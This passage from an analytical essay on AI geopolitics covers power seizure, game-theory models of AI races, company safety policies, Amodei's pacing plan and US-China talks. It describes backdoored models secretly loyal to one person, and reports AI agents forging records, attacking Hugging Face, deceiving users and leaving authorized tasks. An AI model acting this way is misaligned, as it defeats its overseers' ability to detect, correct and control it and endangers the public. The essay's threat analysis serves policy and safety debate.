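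How much the law matters also depends on where a person lives. An American whose messages a government AI reads without a warrant may be able to sue. A Chinese citizen has little hope of stopping the same thing, so the difference between the two systems matters a great deal to both of them. A Brazilian has less protection from either government. The American constitution's limits on searches generally don't cover foreigners abroad, and American intelligence agencies can already collect their communications without individual warrants. Brazilians might still prefer a superpower with elections and a free press, because its voters and journalists can sometimes restrain what it does abroad, though Brazilians couldn't vote in those elections themselves.

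### A few people inside the leading country

Particular people would control a superintelligence, rather than "America" or "China" as a whole, and they might not be the people their country's laws put in charge. Tom Davidson, whose model of economic dominance came up earlier, and two colleagues at Forethought have argued that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy.

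Advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and within three hours of the declaration lawmakers had entered the building and voted to end martial law. If the president had had obedient robots to send instead, he would not have depended on the soldiers' willingness to use force.

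Replacing people with AI can make a plot less likely to be refused or exposed. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers and officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is about half a percent. If AI can do the work of 45 of them, the chance that the remaining 5 all go along is 59 percent.

Another way is to build secret loyalty into the AI. A few engineers might train a model to behave normally in every test but side with their chief executive in a crisis. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Years later the army, the tax office and the police might all be using systems secretly loyal to one person, who could then stage a coup without any soldier having to betray anyone.

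The plotters might also have much better AI than everyone else. If a company's leaders could use a million copies of an unreleased model to plan, hack and persuade, while Congress and the courts had only last year's public version, others might not understand what was happening in time. Rules about released models would not help much. One complaint on Mowshowitz's list is that a framework Anthropic adopted alongside its main safety policy contains nothing binding about internal use of its models. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That may be reasonable for ordinary research, but a group with exclusive access would begin with internal use.

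Democracies have defenses against people using AI to seize power. Employees can talk to reporters, rival companies can notice suspicious behavior, and judges can order investigations. Competing laboratories may be especially useful, because conspirators inside one would not control the others' systems. A single national project would remove that protection. In China, the party's leader already commands the army and faces no independent courts, so a seizure of power might look less like a coup than like the leader escaping the rest of the party's control. People who already had few political rights would lose less, but the loss could still be serious, because other senior officials are among the few people who can restrain or replace a Chinese leader.

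Technical checks could help in either country. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders, require several people to approve major uses, keep records that nobody can change, and let outside experts search for hidden loyalties. But most of these checks depend on the same science that METR found inadequate. If evaluators can't tell an aligned model from one that has learned to pass alignment tests, they will have trouble finding a loyalty that developers deliberately hid. Records are also less useful if agents can forge them, as some of OpenAI's agents learned to do.

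A person who prefers an American lead should want to know which Americans would control the system and who could stop them. An American system that answered to one unaccountable person might be worse than a Chinese system that answered to a divided leadership. It would very probably be worse than a French or Canadian system overseen by working courts and an elected parliament.

### When the builder's country would matter

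| What happens | How much the builder's country matters |
|---|---|
| The system escapes everyone's control | Not at all from then on, though the country may have made the escape more or less likely |
| A few people seize the system | Little, compared with who those people are |
| Lawful institutions keep control, but rivals stay strong | A great deal for people under that government, much less for others |
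| Lawful institutions keep control and the lead is decisive | A great deal for everyone, perhaps permanently |

People who say the right country must win usually have the last row in mind, and that outcome requires several things to happen. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the builder keeps control, a 70 percent chance that no small group then seizes the system, and a 20 percent chance that the lead is decisive. The chance of all three is then about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who expects a fast takeoff would put the chance of a decisive lead much higher. If it were 90 percent, the chance of all three would be about 38 percent.

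Even 8 percent is a lot if it determines how the world is governed for centuries, so a government with these beliefs could still reasonably want to lead. But it should care at least as much about raising the 60 and 70 percent probabilities. If it raised both to 90 percent, the chance that people lose control of the AI or that a small group takes control of the world would drop from 58 percent to 19 percent, and people in every country would be safer.

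## Whether competition makes catastrophe more likely

Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to spend less time on safety. But competition can also reward care, if customers and employees prefer a company that takes fewer risks. Researchers have used game theory to study when a race would lead developers to take more risk, and decisions by AI companies and governments in 2026 provide a rough test of their conclusions.

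### Teams that can win by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill level minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. A winning team with a safety level of 0.7 would therefore have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

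Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1 and each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

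| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger in this model. Armstrong and his co-authors were more surprised that knowing the teams' relative skill raises it too. Suppose everyone knows that the most skilled team is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would accept the resulting chance of disaster, about 70 percent, because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own level to 0.2, where the runner-up could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader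 still wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.4.

A team that doesn't know any team's skill, including its own, has less reason to take risks. Cutting its safety level slightly would rarely change who wins, but would make disaster more likely whenever it won.

Adding teams can make the race safer in one situation, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

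By this model, today's conditions look bad, because several companies are close together and can see that from public test scores. But the model's percentages depend on quantities nobody can measure, such as how much speed a company gains by skipping a precaution. The model also leaves out agreements between rivals, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Its finding that information raises the risk applies to information about how skilled rivals are. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise could lower the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

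### Two models of countries, with different answers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries would choose to accelerate AGI development. The country that builds AGI first gets a value of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a probability x, less than one half, of being first.

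Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20 percent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would have had at the normal pace. If c is 3, they are in a coordination game, or what Katzke and Futerman called a trust dilemma, because neither wants to accelerate first but each would accelerate if it expected the other to.

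In this model a country always matches a rival that accelerates, no matter how large c is, because the rival's acceleration alone creates the whole danger and holding back can't reduce it.

Abraham and her co-authors also consider a game with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any of them and each round brings ordinary benefits from better AI. If the countries can punish cheating by accelerating forever afterward, restraint can last, provided that AGI is probably still far off and the normal pace brings enough benefits in the meantime. The first condition implies that an agreement gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer. The second may be hard to meet, because a company that accelerates usually has better products to sell.

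*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two countries either races or pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. A safe win has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of −C, where C can be much larger than 1.

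Their formulas give the following results for two hostile countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and place no value on a rival's safe win. In the last column, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice.

| What happens | Range of C if the countries are level | Range of C if one is clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
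| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Pausing can make sense here even against a rival that races, because a country that pauses might still win, and would do so safely. This is the main reason Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer from Abraham and colleagues. Their answer also differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who assume that the most hostile teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be far worse than losing, even between bitter enemies, which gives a country less reason to gamble.

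The word "pause" is misleading, though. When both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk at all. In a real moratorium nobody would win, and even very careful development would carry some risk. The model therefore supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban. (Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

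Leaders' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and his co-authors argue that concern is rising. They cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it is shown to be safe, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Biden's order on AI safety. This is good evidence about the public and some governments, but weaker evidence about the people now in charge in Washington, since Trump has revoked Biden's order.

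### How much risk a fearful government would accept

A simple example shows how fear of a rival affects these choices. Suppose an American official values a controlled American win at 1, a controlled Chinese win at v, and loss of control at 0. If neither country races, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and there is a 10 percent chance that people lose control. If only the United States races, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent, but the chance that people lose control rises to r.

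The expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) for not racing and (1 − r) × (0.8 + 0.2v) for racing. Setting these equal and solving for r gives the highest risk at which racing is at least as good as not racing.

| Value of a Chinese win (v) | Value of not racing | Highest acceptable chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 16% |
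| 1 | 0.90 | 10% |

Two officials could agree about every technical fact and still disagree about whether to race. One who sees a Chinese win as nearly as bad as losing control would accept more than a one-in-three chance of disaster, while one who sees it as only somewhat worse than an American win would accept at most 16 percent. But the danger falls on everyone, including people with no stake in the contest. A Brazilian who thought an American win and a Chinese win equally good would gain nothing from the race and would want no added risk.

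The official also has to consider what China will do. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent if one country races and 30 percent if both do, and that the chance of winning returns to 50 percent when both race. With v at 0.2, a mutual race is worth 0.42 to the official, compared with 0.54 if neither races. But if China is certain to race, holding back is worth only 0.29, so the official will race too. With v at 0.8, holding back while China races is worth 0.67 and racing is worth 0.63, so the official would hold back.

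Someone who wants to prevent a race could therefore try to change v as well as r. Reassuring countries that a winner would respect their independence raises v, and better evidence about the danger changes leaders' estimates of r. Exaggerating how bad a rival's win would be makes people accept more risk.

### What companies did when waiting was expensive

AI companies have sometimes made their caution depend on how cautious their competitors are. Under its April 2025 safety policy, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. According to The Next Web, the organizers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not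 a safe AI company" cited this decision.

Both policies fit the models. A company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping, and it may not reduce the danger much if its rivals continue.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the model, which was planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI held it back without any promise from Anthropic or Google to wait. But the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, and OpenAI also had a selfish reason to hold back, because few customers want an agent that deceives them. The episode shows that a company will accept some delay to avoid a harm that would partly fall on itself, but it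 is weaker evidence about whether a company would wait a year to reduce a danger to everyone.

People inside a company may also disagree with its strategy. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal AI systems could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. Employees can threaten to leave, which gives a company a reason for caution that none of the three models includes.

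Amodei thinks competition for staff can make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing safety research. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

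### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He said AI had begun to advance drastically faster that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

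Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now he thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its promises.
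2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but made the other steps depend on other people. A company in a coordination game might sensibly do the same. Evaluators don't slow the company down much, and if it and its rivals all agreed to slow down, evaluators would let the rivals confirm that it was doing so. Amodei notes that companies would need the government's help with the second step, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

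Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of several other large AI companies supported the call. Their support suggests that a law binding all of them might meet less resistance than we would expect from the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't prove that they would slow down, since a company loses nothing by saying it would wait if everyone else did.

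In his November essay, Amodei proposed such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable. He argues that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

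### Whether slowing down helps China

The most common objection to pacing is in the title of an article by Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In the moratorium model, this is the case where the leader pauses and the follower races. With the figures used above, the leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. So the danger is real, at least if the follower doesn't fear a catastrophe much.

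How much an American slowdown would shrink the country's lead depends on where China's progress comes from. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed for a year. If China's speed doesn't change, the lead disappears. If half of China's progress comes from following American work, and that half also slows to half speed, China makes nine months of progress while the United States makes six, so the lead shrinks to three months. Many Chinese developers seem to learn from American models, and American companies have far more computing power. American companies could therefore probably slow down somewhat without falling behind, but a long pause by the United States alone would be much riskier.

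Amodei tries to answer the objection by combining pacing with the limits on China's access to chips that he called for in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But these limits make his third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with a plan meant to keep it behind.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also sees a contradiction in wanting an overwhelming lead in a technology that might escape its owner. Amodei could answer that he wants the lead to have time to prevent an escape. But the questions about size and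 duration are fair, because a vague fear can be used to justify almost any risk, and because the answers determine v in the worked example.

### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that two countries want to win the same race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could make people less willing to take precautions or cooperate, even if nobody was racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race for decisive superintelligence, and that American policy based on a belief in such a race could help to create one.

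RAND's model shows how this could happen. Suppose the United States gains 10 from being first and 2 from being second, as before, while China gains 10 and 8. China's gains are closer together because it mainly wants to use AI widely, which it can do with a slightly later system. If c is 1, accelerating alone is worth 2.4 to the United States but only 0.6 to China. China would then keep to the normal pace if the United States did. But once the United States accelerated, China would already be exposed to the danger and would do better by accelerating as well.

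The public evidence about China's aims is mixed. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly concerns adoption and sets a target of more than 70 percent use of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which is some evidence against China seeking a secret and decisive lead. No public evidence shows a national project to build superintelligence.

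On the other side, China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage.

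Chinese companies are clearly competing to build better models, and some want to build superintelligence. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is willing to take great risks to build it first. The state could be hiding such an effort, or it could begin one after watching the United States. Warning signs would include gathering most of the country's best chips into one project, ending the release of open models, and stopping leading researchers from publishing. American officials should look for these signs instead of treating every new Chinese model as a warning sign.

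### The talks between Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese governments held talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 and took the subject up again in 2026, but they haven't agreed to slow down. When Xi visited Washington that September, he and Trump set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The difference is smaller than it sounds because the American term covers all AI.

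In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

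Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (November 21). In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

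These steps could prevent some disasters. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Shared testing methods could also help the two governments agree on how dangerous a model is, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. But the steps don't make racing less attractive to a government that still expects to gain from it, and they don't require either country to let the other check anything.

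### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

An agreement can hold even if inspection is imperfect. In the worked example with v at 0.2, keeping the agreement is worth 0.54 to the official. Secretly racing is worth 0.67 if nobody notices, and 0.42 if China finds out in time and races too. The official will therefore keep the agreement if the chance of being caught in time is above about 52 percent. An official with v at 0.8 would keep it without any inspection, because keeping it would be worth 0.81 and racing alone would be worth 0.77.

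Being caught "in time" is the difficult part. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in three months, an inspection once a year would be nearly useless. Inspectors would need to know several things:

- **Where the chips are.** Few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could register them at the factory and count them in data centers. Satellite images and electricity use could help to reveal undeclared sites. Smuggled chips and existing stocks would be harder to trace.
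- **What the chips are doing.** The same data center can serve customers or train a new model. Inspectors could keep records of the work and repeat a sample of the calculations to check them, but they would have to do this without copying the model.
- **What the companies know.** A new algorithm could make a small hidden project dangerous. Evaluators working inside the companies, private interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would help here.

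A simple limit on computing power would not last, mainly because algorithms are improving. If they keep getting six times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,700 in a year and fewer than 300 in two. The limit would have to fall just as quickly, or the agreement would also have to slow research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide.

Embedded evaluators already exist, and Amodei calls them the key step for making pacing verifiable. But American evaluators inside Anthropic would not by themselves convince Beijing, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access as its own staff. One solution would be a jointly chosen team that reported only whether a company had stayed within the agreed limits. That would also reduce the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified, because rivals would learn whether a promise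 had been kept without learning exactly how close the race was.

The governments would still have to agree on what to freeze. If both stopped at their present level, the United States would keep its lead in chips and models, and China might see the agreement as a way to make its inferiority permanent. If the United States offered chips in exchange for inspections, it would give up part of that lead before it knew whether China would comply. American and Soviet negotiators failed to solve a similar problem in 1946, when each side wanted the other to take the first risk.
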